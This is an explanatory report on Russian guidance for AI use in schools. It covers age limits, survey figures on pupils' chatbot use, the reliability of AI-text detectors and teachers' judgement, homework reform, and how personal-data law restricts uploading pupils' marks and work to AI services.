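Russian discussions of the subject often draw on research with adults. *Сценарии влияния ИИ на образование* (2026), a report by the Russian industry association Цифровая экономика, warns that passive use of AI weakens critical thinking, while well-planned use can strengthen it. It bases the warning partly on a survey of 319 office workers, a study of 666 people of various ages, and an essay-writing experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. None of these shows how using a chatbot for schoolwork affects an eleven-year-old.

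### Whether the experiments support limits at grades 5 and 10

None of these trials tested the ministry's age boundaries, which would require giving the same tool to pupils on either side of a boundary and comparing the results.

The Turkish result even counts somewhat against the scheme. The pupils who learned less were about 14 to 17, so many of them were as old as the Russian pupils who get the most freedom. The difference in learning came from whether the software gave pupils answers or hints.

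There are reasonable arguments for caution with primary pupils. Young children are still learning to read, and they know too little to notice most false statements. But these arguments rest on common sense, and they don't explain why the limit should fall between grades 4 and 5 rather than a year or two later.

The limits probably fall after grades 4 and 9 for administrative reasons. Pupils in Russia move to a new state standard at both points, and after grade 4 subject teachers also take over from the single primary teacher. Limits at these points are easy to remember, and schools can apply them without assessing each child. This is a reasonable basis for the limits, as long as nobody takes the grade 10 boundary to mean that older pupils can safely use any chatbot for any task.

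The evidence better supports the teacher's right to bar AI from a task, because the harm in both Turkey and England came from software doing the part of the work that makes pupils learn. A teacher could also allow AI only for hints. The published accounts include no such condition, although the Turkish experiment suggests that it would matter more than which grade the pupil is in.

### How many Russian pupils already use AI

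About 79% of pupils in grades 6–11 use neural networks, and 60% do so at least once a week, according to an HSE study. Sostav's *Нейросети стали частью школьной жизни* (2026) reports these figures, summarising an article in the newspaper Ведомости. Among the oldest pupils the share is 87%. Pupils most often ask for a simple explanation of a difficult topic or for information for a lesson. These are the first uses the ministry lets teachers allow from grade 5.

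An earlier report on the HSE research, Life.ru's *«Как ПДД»* (2026), put AI use at 68% in grades 6–7 and 90% among the oldest pupils, and dated the mass spread of AI among children to the 2025/26 school year. The true shares may be higher because, according to RuNews24.ru's *«Почти 90% старшеклассников пользуются ИИ»* (2026), the researchers think some teenagers hide their use to avoid being suspected of cheating.

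*Исследование: 78% российских подростков используют ИИ как обычный инструмент* (Измайлов, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate online survey of 600 pupils aged 14–15. In early 2026, 78% of them used AI, and 71% named study as a purpose.

Daily use is harder to establish. Dvoretskaya's slides state that more than half of Russian teenagers use AI every day and credit the figure to "СПЧ, 2025". These initials normally stand for the Presidential Council for Civil Society and Human Rights, which advises the president and isn't a polling organisation. The slides don't name a report, sample or survey question, so the figure can't be traced further.

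The figure is probably too high for 2025. In October 2025 the audience researcher Mediascope found that 52% of Russians aged 12–17 used neural networks at least once a month but only 16% used them daily, according to www1.ru's *Almost a third of Russians use AI at least once a month* (2025). Even in November 2026, after a year of rapid growth, Москва 24's *Более трети российских подростков ежедневно используют нейросети* (2026) put daily use at just over a third in its headline. Some of the gap may come from what people count as AI, since search engines and voice assistants now have it built in.

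Two other widely quoted figures are too vague to be useful. The digital ministry claims that 80% of Russian children "constantly" use AI assistants, but *Эксперты объяснили, как госрегулирование ИИ сможет обезопасить детей* (Самусенко, Бевза and Бобров, 2026), which reports the claim, doesn't define "constantly" and describes most of this use as entertainment. *Каждая третья семья в России ежедневно использует нейросети* (CNews, 2026) reports that the school platform Дневник.ру found a third of families use AI every day to prepare for lessons, but this figure counts families rather than pupils, and the company sells digital services to schools.

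None of these surveys gives a separate figure for grades 1–4, which face the strictest limit. In Митрофанов's *ИИ как привычка* (2026), the psychologist Diego Nunez says that children start using AI deliberately between the ages of eight and ten, and that it is a settled habit by grade 5. This is one specialist's opinion, but if he is right, many pupils will reach grade 5 with two years of practice that no teacher has guided.

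The way pupils use AI is more worrying than the number who use it. About 80% of pupils in the HSE study had come across errors in its answers. Yet *Доверяют и не проверяют* (CNews, 2026) describes a survey for a new index of children's online safety in which only 13.7% of teenagers said their first step after getting an answer was to check the facts independently. Another 32% started by analysing and reworking the text, which can improve the writing without correcting the errors. Asked about the advantages of AI, 63% named saving time and making the task easier, and 37% named understanding the subject better.

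### Homework, where the teacher can't see

Schools can't enforce any of these limits at home. A third-grader who isn't allowed to use AI in class can still ask the family's smart speaker why leaves are green.

Dmitry Kokarev, who heads a department for digital technology in education, goes further in his slides for teachers, *Нейросети на службе знаний* (2026). He argues that a ban leads the child to use AI in secret, deprives adults of control, and gives the child a reason to practise deceiving them. He compares neural networks with pocket calculators, which people in the 1980s expected to ruin mental arithmetic.

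Half of the parents surveyed by the financial marketplace Финуслуги had at least once noticed their child hiding the use of AI for homework, Говорит Москва reported in *Исследование: две трети школьников уже используют нейросети* (2026). But only 20% of parents disapproved of AI in schoolwork and 22% encouraged it, so bans at home were far from universal. Children may hide it simply because they know they were supposed to do the work themselves.

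The calculator comparison is weaker than it looks. A calculator does one step of a problem and leaves the pupil to decide which step to take, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem and explain it in a schoolchild's style. Schools have also always restricted calculators. They teach arithmetic without them first and still bar them from some tests, which is roughly what the ministry now recommends for AI.

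A rule that covers only schoolwork has to make clear what teachers should set and what counts as doing the work. It can do this without stopping the third-grader from talking to the speaker. Without such a rule, a conscientious pupil can't know whether asking a chatbot to explain photosynthesis is cheating. The experiments give another reason not to leave the choice to pupils, because those in England preferred the chatbot and those in Turkey didn't notice the harm.

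However, if a teacher bars AI from a home essay and then marks it, pupils who obey may get lower marks than classmates who don't. The teacher can avoid this by treating homework as practice and basing the mark on what pupils write or explain in class. Antipov recalls that the head of Rosobrnadzor proposed rethinking homework in the spring of 2026, months before the recommendations, because neural networks had made it an unreliable measure of what a pupil knows.

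Limits on what children do with AI in their own time would have to come from parents or the companies that run the services. At the end of November 2026, members of the human rights council proposed that AI services have a child mode on by default, according to Москва 24's *В СПЧ предложили ввести в нейросетях детский режим по умолчанию* (2026). They argue that current models can tell whether they are dealing with an adult or a child. Parents are not yet a reliable substitute for such a mode, since almost a quarter of the adults in the online-safety survey didn't know whether their child used AI.

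## An essay that may have been written by AI

According to Antipov, the ministry bars pupils from using AI in intermediate and final attestation, and in any other task where they have to demonstrate their own knowledge and skills. Куницына mentions examinations and *контрольные*, the class tests that teachers set during the year. These tests usually aren't attestation, but they plainly require pupils to show what they know.

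A teacher may set an essay as homework either for practice or to find out what her pupils have learned, and it isn't clear from the published accounts which the ministry had in mind. She therefore has to tell the class which it is when she sets the task. If she doesn't, a pupil can fairly say he thought it was practice.

### How much of an essay may come from AI

Life.ru reports that pupils may not present a text, solution, presentation or project as their own if a neural network created all of it. On 20 September Звезда, the defence ministry's television channel, reported a stricter version of the rule, in which pupils may not claim as their own any text created *with the help of* neural networks.

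A pupil who asks a chatbot for a draft and rewrites half of it would comply with the rule as Life.ru reports it, but arguably break Звезда's version. Yet Звезда and RT both report that pupils may use AI for plans, drafts and checking their own work. According to the press accounts, teachers should label AI material, but the accounts mention no such label for pupils, who could otherwise settle the matter by disclosing their use of AI at the end of an essay.

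The ministry also warned that AI-text detectors often make mistakes. Antipov reports that their results are not "unconditional proof", and that the teacher decides after considering the work itself and the circumstances in which the pupil did it. Говорит Москва adds that teachers may still use detectors as a check.

РИА Новости ran a article under a headline about how teachers should check AI work, but it only applied the ministry's checks on lesson materials to pupils' work. An essay can pass all of those checks whether a pupil or an AI wrote it.

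### How AI detectors work

An AI detector has only the finished text to go on. One common method measures how predictable the words are. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a detector can use these probabilities to calculate the text's *perplexity*:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ that of the second, and n is the number of words. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their perplexity is 4. Replacing the last word with a surprising one that has a probability of 1/1,024 raises the perplexity to 16. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity counts as a sign of AI.

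Other detectors are classifiers, models trained on many texts labelled as human or AI-written. They pick up differences in vocabulary, rhythm and sentence structure. With either method, the developer has to choose a cut-off score. A stricter cut-off catches more AI texts but also wrongly flags more work by honest writers.

AI detectors can mistake human writing for AI because people write predictably too. In an April 2026 column about universities, *Защитить студентов от ошибок ИИ-детекторов* ("Protecting students from the errors of AI detectors"), Yana Lantratova, now Russia's human rights commissioner, wrote that good academic prose has many of the features detectors look for, so a carefully written paper can look suspiciously perfect. Citing media reports, she said students were rewriting their theses several times to get below a permitted "percentage of AI". She gave no error rates, but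 detectors can misjudge human writing in the way she described.

Detection errors may affect school essays even more. Pupils preparing for the state examination in Russian practise an essay with a prescribed sequence of parts, and many learn stock phrases to link them. Their essays are also short, which gives a detector less text to analyse.

Pupils who cheat can lower a detector's score by asking the AI for a plainer style, changing some of the words or running the text through software made to disguise it. They can also check the essay with a free detector before handing it in.

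A plagiarism checker can show the source a pupil copied, so the teacher can compare the two passages, but an AI detector gives only a score. A score of "80% AI" can refer to the share of sentences that look generated or to the program's confidence, and neither is the probability that the pupil cheated.

### How often detectors are wrong

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known warning about AI detectors. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the share labelled as AI-written fell to about 12%.

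Detectors have since improved, though unevenly. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best commercial detector, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, while the open-source one performed too badly to use for any serious decision. A teacher who picks a free detector from search results can't easily tell whether it is reliable.

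Both studies used English texts. In a 2022 competition for detecting machine-written Russian, the best entry classified roughly four texts in five correctly, but the machine-written texts came from models older than ChatGPT. No one seems to have published a test of current detectors on essays by Russian schoolchildren. Such a test would need to include pupils whose first language isn't Russian, because the 2023 result suggests that they could be at particular risk.

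### What a flagged essay tells the teacher

Even a fairly accurate detector can lead to many false accusations if most pupils are honest. For example, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would falsely flag almost 50 essays out of 1,000 if nearly all of them were honest.

| AI-written essays | AI-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of all flagged essays |
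|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | about half |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

In the middle row, the detector flags 220 essays, including 40 by pupils who did nothing wrong, and misses 20 that AI wrote. In the top row, the detector is just as accurate, but about half of the essays it flags are by pupils who did nothing wrong, because fewer pupils cheated.

Teachers don't know how many essays are written by AI. The HSE finding that 60% of pupils in grades 6–11 use neural networks every week doesn't show this, because pupils may ask a chatbot to explain a topic without handing in an essay it wrote.

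A better detector helps a great deal. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of honest essays, the share of flagged essays that were honest would fall from 18% to about 4% in the middle row, and from half to about 17% in the top row, where about one accusation in six would still be false.

The errors also add up over a school year. An honest pupil who writes ten essays, each with a 5% chance of a false flag, has a 40% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a pupil's tidy style in October is likely to flag it again in November. The teacher may then take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

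### Whether teachers can tell without a detector

Two-thirds of teachers believe they can tell a pupil's text from one created by AI, according to a survey that Говорит Москва reported in October 2025. Natalia Kopytova, head of the Russian private school Skolka, told RT in November 2026 that teachers shouldn't rely on detectors. In Балакирев's account of the interview, she said that an experienced teacher can usually tell a formulaic AI text from work a pupil has put effort into. Lantratova made the same claim about university lecturers.

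In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Johanna Fleckenstein and colleagues asked teachers to distinguish English essays by pupils from essays by ChatGPT. Experienced teachers recognised only 38% of the AI essays and 73% of the pupils' essays. They were also more confident than their results justified.

At those rates, teachers given 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, would suspect about 292, including about 216 that students wrote themselves. Teachers who judged essays this way would do considerably more harm than the hypothetical detector.

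Markers often miss AI work when nobody has warned them about it. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted answers written by GPT-4 in at-home exams at the University of Reading. Markers failed to flag 94% of these submissions, which got higher marks on average than the students' own.

People can learn to do better. In a 2025 study, Jenna Russell and colleagues asked five people who often used chatbots for writing to judge whether each of 300 English articles was written by AI. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one article. Experience with AI writing therefore seems to matter more than teaching experience, and some of the two-thirds of teachers in the Russian survey may be very good at spotting it.

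A teacher also knows her pupils, an advantage that most of these experiments removed. She may have read a boy's class work for two years and heard him argue about books. This is a good reason for the ministry to have her consider the circumstances. But she is comparing the essay with how he usually writes, and it will also differ from that if he has improved or his mother helped him.

### The dispute over homework

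If neither software nor teachers can reliably identify an AI essay, schools could change the work they set or how they check it. Russian officials were arguing about this before the recommendations came out. The best-known proposal came from Anzor Muzaev, the head of Rosobrnadzor. Antipov dates it to the spring. РИА Новости reported it on 7 June 2026, and Life.ru says Muzaev was speaking on the sidelines of the St Petersburg economic forum.

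Muzaev wanted homework that AI can't do for the child. According to Karpova's report, he suggested projects, practical tasks and learning by heart, and said a task should make the child want to do it himself.

Learning a poem by heart still works, because the pupil has to recite it in front of the class. Projects are a much weaker choice, because current models can produce the plan, the text and the slides. The ministry evidently knows this, since its rule on authorship covers presentations and projects. AI is less useful to a pupil who has to build or measure something himself, although he can still make up the measurements.

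In July Vladislav Grib, deputy secretary of the Civic Chamber, a state advisory body, proposed changing how teachers check homework rather than the tasks themselves. He told РИА Новости that pupils should explain aloud how they had done their homework. Вести.ру quotes him as saying that otherwise a pupil could use AI, hand in the work and get "a five", the top mark. Grib called this self-deception for both pupils and teachers, and asked for more lesson time for checking.

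Anatoly Wasserman, a member of the State Duma, replied the same day. Mironov reports that Wasserman thought the idea worth trying but doubted that teachers would have time to question everyone. He expected pupils to gamble on not being asked, just as many students revise only some of the examination topics and hope to draw one they know.

He is right about the time, since three minutes each for 25 pupils would take 75 minutes, far longer than a lesson. But the gamble is less attractive than he suggests. If the teacher picks five of the 25 at random each time, a pupil who always uses AI has an 80% chance of avoiding being picked once but only about an 11% chance of avoiding it ten times in a row. Five pupils would still take 15 minutes, a large part of a lesson, so Grib's proposal depends on the extra time he asked for.

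In September, presidential aide Andrei Fursenko took a similar view to Grib's, but assumed that pupils would use AI whatever the school did. Monavista Daily, relaying an interview with TASS, reports that he wanted teachers to discuss the result and find out whether pupils had understood the task and the answer they got with AI, and whether they could apply that answer to other questions. He left the details to teachers.

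Oleg Golubev, who heads the IT department at Letovo, a selective private school near Moscow, went further in October. He told Говорит Москва that using homework to test skills was becoming "absolutely pointless", because homework is now for practising them. He wanted pupils to show how they worked rather than the result. His approach fits the learning experiments better than Muzaev's search for tasks that AI can't do. A pupil still needs to practise writing arguments even if a chatbot writes better ones.

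None of these men proposed abolishing homework, and the public would probably object if they did. According to a July headline on Вести.ру, 69% of Russians oppose abolishing it.

By November, Говорит Москва reports, Muzaev expected a shift towards oral and practical tasks at every level in the coming years, including the state examination at the end of school. Парламентская газета says he also told a meeting of parents about an experiment in which AI helps to mark homework and class tests, though the teacher still gives the final mark. This could free teachers for the conversations that Grib wants, but if it doesn't save them enough time, AI may both write and mark some homework, with little thought from pupils or teachers.

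### One suspicious essay

Suppose a grade 10 teacher sets a homework essay on Goncharov's novel *Oblomov*. A boy who usually writes short, uneven paragraphs hands in two polished pages arguing that the hero's idleness is a protest against the pointless bustle of St Petersburg.

The teacher should first recall what she told the class. If she barred AI, or made clear that the essay was a test of their own knowledge, the boy had fair warning. If she said nothing, she can still ask how he wrote it, but she has less reason to treat AI help as cheating.

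A teacher may want to paste the essay into an online detector. Detectors make errors, and uploading the essay could also go against the advice on pupils' data. Life.ru lists pupils' work among the things teachers shouldn't upload to public AI services without separate consent. Essays the pupil has written in class are better evidence. A large difference in style gives the teacher a reason to talk to him, though help from a tutor or extra time to write could also explain it.

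Kopytova recommends asking for an oral explanation, looking at drafts, or setting a similar task during the lesson. An oral explanation is the quickest option. The teacher might ask which of Oblomov's visitors in the opening chapters best supports the boy's argument. If he has worked the idea out, he could mention Sudbinsky, the civil servant whose career leaves him no time for anything else. She could then ask how the argument explains Oblomov's failure to marry Olga, which doesn't involve office work or bustle.

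A good answer doesn't prove that he wrote the essay, because he may have studied what the chatbot gave him. In that case he has still learned something about the novel and would pass Fursenko's test. A bad answer doesn't prove that the chatbot wrote it either, because shy pupils freeze and some people write far better than they speak. It helps to ask in private and let him keep the essay in front of him.

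Drafts are useful evidence that a pupil wrote an essay if they show the argument changing, such as through a crossed-out paragraph or a discarded example. They are weaker evidence than they used to be, because a chatbot can write a rough version on request and the ministry apparently lets pupils use AI for drafts. A document's editing history is harder to fake, but a pupil who slowly retypes an AI text leaves a plausible one. A missing draft is weak evidence of AI use unless the teacher asked the class to keep drafts.

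If she is still unsure, she can give him fifteen minutes in class to write a paragraph on a related question, such as whether Oblomov's energetic friend Stolz lives any better. She should compare the thinking with that in the essay and pay less attention to polish, because nearly everyone writes more roughly when timed. Setting the same paragraph for the whole class would avoid singling him out and give her a fair comparison.

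A quotation in the essay that appears in no edition of *Oblomov* could be stronger evidence than all of this, because chatbots sometimes invent quotations. The student might have copied it from a website that misquotes the novel, but the teacher can ask him where he found it and check his answer.

After investigating, the teacher may still not know who wrote the essay. She can then mark the paragraph the pupil wrote in front of her without deciding whether he cheated, provided she has told the class that such follow-up work counts. Kopytova's school tries to avoid these investigations by having pupils state which tasks they did with AI and how they checked the result. That works only if pupils don't automatically lose marks for an honest statement.

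### Penalties and appeals

None of the press accounts mentions a penalty. A teacher who concludes that AI wrote the essay could ask for a new one, refuse to mark it or give it a 2, the usual failing mark. Writing a new essay would give the boy the practice he missed. A 2 would make it look as if he didn't know the novel, when the problem was that he broke the rules. The school could discipline him only if its own rules allowed it.

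Some Russian universities are more explicit. Skoltech (2025), a technical university in Moscow, treats breaches of its AI policy as violations of academic integrity that may lead to disciplinary action. Skoltech's students are adults or nearly so, and a school might reasonably want something gentler for a twelve-year-old. But with an explicit policy, the school's pupils would at least know what to expect.

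The accounts also don't cover appeals, how sure a teacher must be, whether the pupil may see a detector's report, or whether a second teacher should read the essay. But under Article 45 of the education law, families can take a dispute to a school commission on which parents and staff have equal numbers of seats. The commission can consider how the school applied its own rules.

Such a commission would have trouble judging a teacher's impression that an essay "doesn't sound like him". It could learn much more from the written instructions for the task, the boy's earlier class work, the new paragraph and a note of what he said when she asked him about Olga. A teacher who expects a dispute should keep all four.

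## Pupils' personal data in an AI service

A teacher who pastes a pupil's essay into an online detector, or uploads a list of marks or a photograph of an exercise book to an AI service, sends pupils' data to an outside company. The recommendations tell teachers to keep such material out of AI services, but they also let teachers use AI to analyse pupils' results. None of the published accounts explains how teachers can do both.

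### What teachers should keep out

The fullest list is in a press-service statement that РИА Новости quoted on 26 September. It covers marks, pupils' work, and information about pupils, parents and school staff. It also covers character references, which Russian schools write for other institutions to describe a pupil's conduct and abilities, as well as orders, directives, memos and any other confidential or internal material. Pupils have a shorter rule, which according to Звезда bars them from giving confidential information to a neural network.

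Two qualifications appear in only some of the accounts. Говорит Москва reports that information must be depersonalised if the teacher uses third-party servers. Российская газета reports that a teacher needs separate parental consent to upload data that could identify a child, and that the consent must state the risks.

When schools notify parents that they use AI, they must also explain the purpose, according to Antipov. This notice doesn't replace consent. If a teacher announces at a parents' meeting that she prepares worksheets with a chatbot, the parents haven't thereby agreed to let her upload their children's marks.

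Press accounts again differ on whether uploading pupils' personal data to an AI service is advised against or banned. РИА Новости says it is "not recommended", while Российская газета says teachers "may not" do it. The milder wording seems more reliable, because РИА Новости was quoting the ministry and Российская газета was summarising. But Говорит Москва had already reported a prohibition on 14 September, citing the recommendations themselves, so the document may be stricter than the press release.

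The difference matters mainly for material that 152-FZ doesn't cover, such as a memo about the canteen rota.

### How to analyse marks without uploading them

Митрофанов reports conflicting advice. Teachers may use AI to analyse results, keep electronic gradebooks and spot learning difficulties early, but they shouldn't upload information about pupils or their marks.

Read literally, the list rules out even marks without names, because marks are listed separately from information about pupils. The ministry is very unlikely to have meant this for every service, since software can't spot a pupil's difficulties without some record of their progress. The accounts suggest three ways to resolve this.

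| Possible answer | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Depersonalise the data | A one-off analysis of test results | A gradebook, which has to show whose marks they are |
| Use a state educational system | Gradebooks and regular monitoring | Schools whose system has no suitable AI tool |
| Get parental consent | Help for one pupil whose family agrees | A whole class, if some families refuse |

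Depersonalisation is the best-supported explanation of how results can be analysed, because Говорит Москва mentions it directly after the list of prohibited material. It can't explain the permission to keep gradebooks. Those are most likely kept in a state system that already holds the names and marks, and the ministry gives such systems priority. This is also consistent with Life.ru's version of the rule, in which the restriction covers uploads to *public* AI services.

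The education law supports the same conclusion. Since 2023, Article 16 has required schools to use state information systems for online and distance teaching that involves pupils' personal data. It is debatable whether analysing marks after a lesson counts as either kind of teaching, but a school that keeps named data inside the state system does not need to settle this.

No published account sets out this division between the two answers. A headteacher who wants to rely on it would first need to know whether the AI tool in the state system passes requests to an outside company. Antipov reports that the planned rules for Russian models would keep requests and stored data in Russia, but data on a company's server there would still be on a third-party server.

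### Which of 28 pupils are falling behind in algebra

Suppose a teacher of 28 eighth-graders wants to know who needs help before the end of term. The quickest way is to copy the gradebook into a chatbot and add what she knows: "These are the marks for class 8B at School No. 12. Who is falling behind, and why? Artyom Sokolov has 4, 4, 2, 2. He was in hospital in November and his parents are divorcing."

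This request contains a child's name, school, class and marks, a fact about his health, and his parents' divorce. The health and family details would also add little to the analysis, because they don't show which part of algebra he has missed.

For a depersonalised request, she gives each pupil a random code and keeps the list of codes and names at school. She then enters only the percentage each pupil scored in three topic tests. Three of the 28 rows might look like this:

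| Code | Algebraic fractions | Square roots | Quadratic equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | 85 | 80 | 45 |
| M2 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| R5 | 70 | absent | 35 |

She asks the service to pick out every pupil whose score has dropped by 25 points or more, or who has scored below 55 in every test, and to suggest what each should revise. All three qualify. K7 coped well until quadratic equations. M2 is weak throughout but improving, and should probably go back to fractions. R5 missed the test on square roots and may have missed the lessons too. That would explain the trouble with quadratic equations, because the formula for solving them contains a square root.

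The topic scores are more useful here than an overall average, because K7's average of 70 looks safe even though the pupil's scores have just fallen steeply. The teacher can now look up the three pupils' names and check their exercise books, since the scores alone can't show whether K7 misunderstood the formula or had a bad day.

She could also get much of this without uploading any marks. She could ask the chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that highlights a drop of 25 points, then use it on a school computer in the gradebook that contains the pupils' names. This is probably the better choice for 28 pupils and three tests.

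### How a child can be recognised without a name

The word "absent" may be enough to identify R5. If only one pupil missed the test on square roots, everyone in the class knows who it was, and anyone who sees the table can read his other scores.

Details that seem harmless can identify a pupil when combined. Suppose the teacher includes each pupil's sex and month of birth, and the class has 14 girls and 14 boys whose birthdays are spread evenly over the year. The chance that none of a pupil's 13 classmates of the same sex was born in the same month is (11/12)¹³, or about 32%, so these two details would single out about nine of the 28 children. A more specific detail, such as "moved here from Kazan in September", would single out one child by itself.

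A long run of marks can identify a pupil almost as well as a name. Ten marks on a scale from 2 to 5 can form more than a million sequences, so two pupils will seldom have the same one, and a colleague with access to the gradebook could match each row to a child. Codes that follow the alphabetical order of the class register also identify pupils, because pupil 17 is the seventeenth name on the list. The file may also contain a hidden column of names, or have the school and class in its title.

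An employee of the AI company probably couldn't recognise R5 from three scores, but a classmate's parent could if the conversation became public. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link appeared in Google's search results.

The teacher can protect R5 by leaving that row out and assessing the pupil herself. She can replace exact scores with bands such as "below 50", though K7's fall would then look less dramatic. Pupils' written work is much harder to depersonalise. An essay about a grandfather's farm can identify its author even after the teacher removes the name, and removing the farm as well would leave little to analyse.

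### Who the law holds responsible for the data

152-FZ, passed in 2006, defines personal data as any information that relates directly or indirectly to an identified or identifiable person. R5's row can meet that definition even if it contains no name. The law places most duties on the *operator*, whoever organises or carries out the processing and decides its purpose, which data it involves and what is done with them.

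The school is the operator of the personal data in a gradebook. It doesn't need the parents' consent to record marks there, because the education law obliges it to keep track of each pupil's results, but that obligation doesn't cover sending the marks to a chatbot.

A school may have another organisation process data on its behalf, but Article 6 normally requires the person's consent and an instruction that sets out the data, the purpose and the duty of confidentiality. The school remains responsible to the family for what that organisation does. A teacher who clicks "accept" on a chatbot's standard terms is unlikely to have met the Article 6 conditions. If the chatbot company then trains its models on what the teacher typed, it is using the data for its own purpose and arguably becomes an operator too.

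Depersonalisation doesn't remove all of these duties. The law defines it as making it impossible to tell whose data they are *without additional information*, and the algebra teacher's list of codes is such information. European law calls this kind of coding pseudonymisation and still treats the result as personal data. In Russia too, the school has to protect the list, and it is safest to assume that 152-FZ still applies to the coded table.

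### What parents have to agree to

Article 9 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, conscious and unambiguous. In a dispute, the operator must prove that it obtained consent. Since 1 September 2025, the operator must obtain consent separately from any other document the person signs, so a school can't obtain it by adding a line about AI to its admission form.

The ministry's request for separate consent therefore largely repeats the law. Its requirement to state the risks goes further, because the law requires written consent to include details such as the purpose, the data and the period, but not the risks. A useful form would name the AI service, list the data the teacher will enter and the reason for entering them, and state that the company may keep them.

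Parents can refuse consent or withdraw it later. If they withdraw it, the operator normally has to stop processing the data and destroy them. But a school can't easily make a company remove a child's details from a model the company has already trained, which is a good reason to keep names out of the service even when parents would agree to include them.

### Storage in Russia

Russian law restricts where pupils' personal data may be stored, even if a parent consents. Since 2015, operators that collect Russian citizens' personal data have had to record and store it in databases in Russia. An amendment in force since 1 July 2025 turned this duty into a direct prohibition on using foreign databases when collecting the data, with a few exceptions.

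A teacher who copies marks from a Russian gradebook into an American chatbot is transferring abroad data that the school collected lawfully in Russia. Since March 2023, an operator such as a school has had to notify Roskomnadzor, the federal agency that enforces 152-FZ, before it starts such transfers. The United States isn't on the agency's list of countries with adequate protection, so the school would normally also have to wait for the agency to review the notice, and few schools are likely to go through this process for the marks from one test.

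### Fines for schools

Article 13.11 of the Code of Administrative Offences sets the fines. A law that took effect on 30 May 2025 raised many of them and added separate fines for leaks. The amounts below are for a first offence, in roubles.

| Offence | Responsible official | Organisation | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing data without a legal basis or for an incompatible purpose | 50,000–100,000 | 150,000–300,000 | May 2025 |
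| Processing without written consent where the law requires it | 100,000–300,000 | 300,000–700,000 | December 2023 |
| Breaking the rule on storage in Russia | 100,000–200,000 | 1–6 million | December 2019 |
| Failing to report a leak in time | 400,000–800,000 | 1–3 million | May 2025 |
| Leaking data on 1,000 to 10,000 people | 200,000–400,000 | 3–5 million | May 2025 |
| Leaking special categories of data, such as health | 1–1.3 million | 10–15 million | May 2025 |

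A teacher who uploads the marks of 28 pupils would most likely expose the school to the fine in the first row, because the general fines for leaks apply only when at least 1,000 people are affected. The fine for leaking health data has no such minimum, so the remark about Artyom's stay in hospital could in principle cost the school far more than all the marks together. A regulator would still have to show that the upload counted as a leak.

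An operator that discovers a leak has 24 hours to notify Roskomnadzor and 72 hours to report what its investigation found. A school can meet these deadlines only if the teacher tells someone what she uploaded, and she may be reluctant to if she expects a reprimand.

### Leaks from state systems

State systems can also leak data. In December 2022 DLBI, a Russian service that monitors data leaks, reported that someone had published a database attributed to the Moscow Electronic School, the city's platform for lessons and gradebooks. Moscow's IT department disputed that the data were genuine. The case did not involve generative AI, but it weakens the assumption that a gradebook with pupils' names is safe because the state runs it. A platform that serves a whole city also holds far more children's records than a teacher could paste into a chatbot.

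### What pupils enter themselves

Most of these rules don't apply to a pupil who uses a chatbot at home, because 152-FZ exempts people who process data for personal and family purposes, as long as they don't violate anyone else's rights. The pupil can tell the chatbot his name, his school and why he is unhappy there without the school knowing.

In an interview that Звезда reported on 20 November 2026, Kravtsov said that almost all pupils use AI, mainly foreign models. He said that when the ministry asked pupils about this, they didn't understand that their personal data leak out and could be used to harm them as adults. He gave no figures and no example of such harm, and "almost all" goes beyond what the HSE researchers found. The concern is still reasonable, because a teenager can't know who will hold their conversations in ten years.

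According to Antipov, teachers must explain the rules of information security before pupils start working with AI. The algebra table, filled in for an invented class, would make a good lesson for this. By trying to work out who R5 is, pupils will see why leaving out a name isn't enough to keep someone anonymous.

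## The preference for Russian AI models

The advice on which AI service to choose may be the first part of the recommendations to become compulsory. According to Antipov, the ministry gives priority to services built on Russian *sovereign* and *national* models, and to those inside state educational systems. Both terms are legal categories from a law Vladimir Putin signed in July 2026. The rules on them take effect only on 1 March 2027, so no model had either status when the ministry wrote to the regions, and none has it yet.

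Until the first models qualify, a teacher can follow the advice only by choosing a Russian company's service over a foreign one. The summary in Российская газета mentions national models but not sovereign ones. It would be odd to leave out sovereign models, since they have to meet stricter conditions, so the summary probably uses "national" in the everyday sense.

### Whether teachers may use foreign services

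None of the published accounts mentions foreign AI services. "Priority" means that teachers should try Russian models first, but it doesn't forbid the alternatives. Говорит Москва reports that teachers must depersonalise data when they use third-party servers, so the ministry evidently expects some of them to use services outside the state systems. Those servers could all belong to Russian companies, though, so the requirement doesn't show whether teachers may use foreign services.

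Based on the published evidence, a teacher who asks a Chinese chatbot for a photosynthesis worksheet goes against the ministry's preference but does not break a ban, unless her school has a stricter rule. If she enters pupils' names, she has a problem with personal data law wherever the model comes from.

### Sovereign and national models

The law covers what it calls large fundamental models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives their definition as programs that perform many intellectual tasks at a human level and have at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models behind the well-known chatbots have far more parameters than that.

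The categories differ mainly in how much a developer may borrow from abroad. The table combines РАПСИ's account of the law, *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026), with the draft rules that Sostav described in November.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian company, at every stage of the model's life | A Russian developer who controls the model's essential characteristics |
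| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open licence, including other large models |
| Technical control | The developer can repeat the whole development, including training | The developer can freely retrain the model and change its functions (draft rule) |
| Requests and stored data | In data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies | The same |
| Content | Must conform to Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values" | The same |

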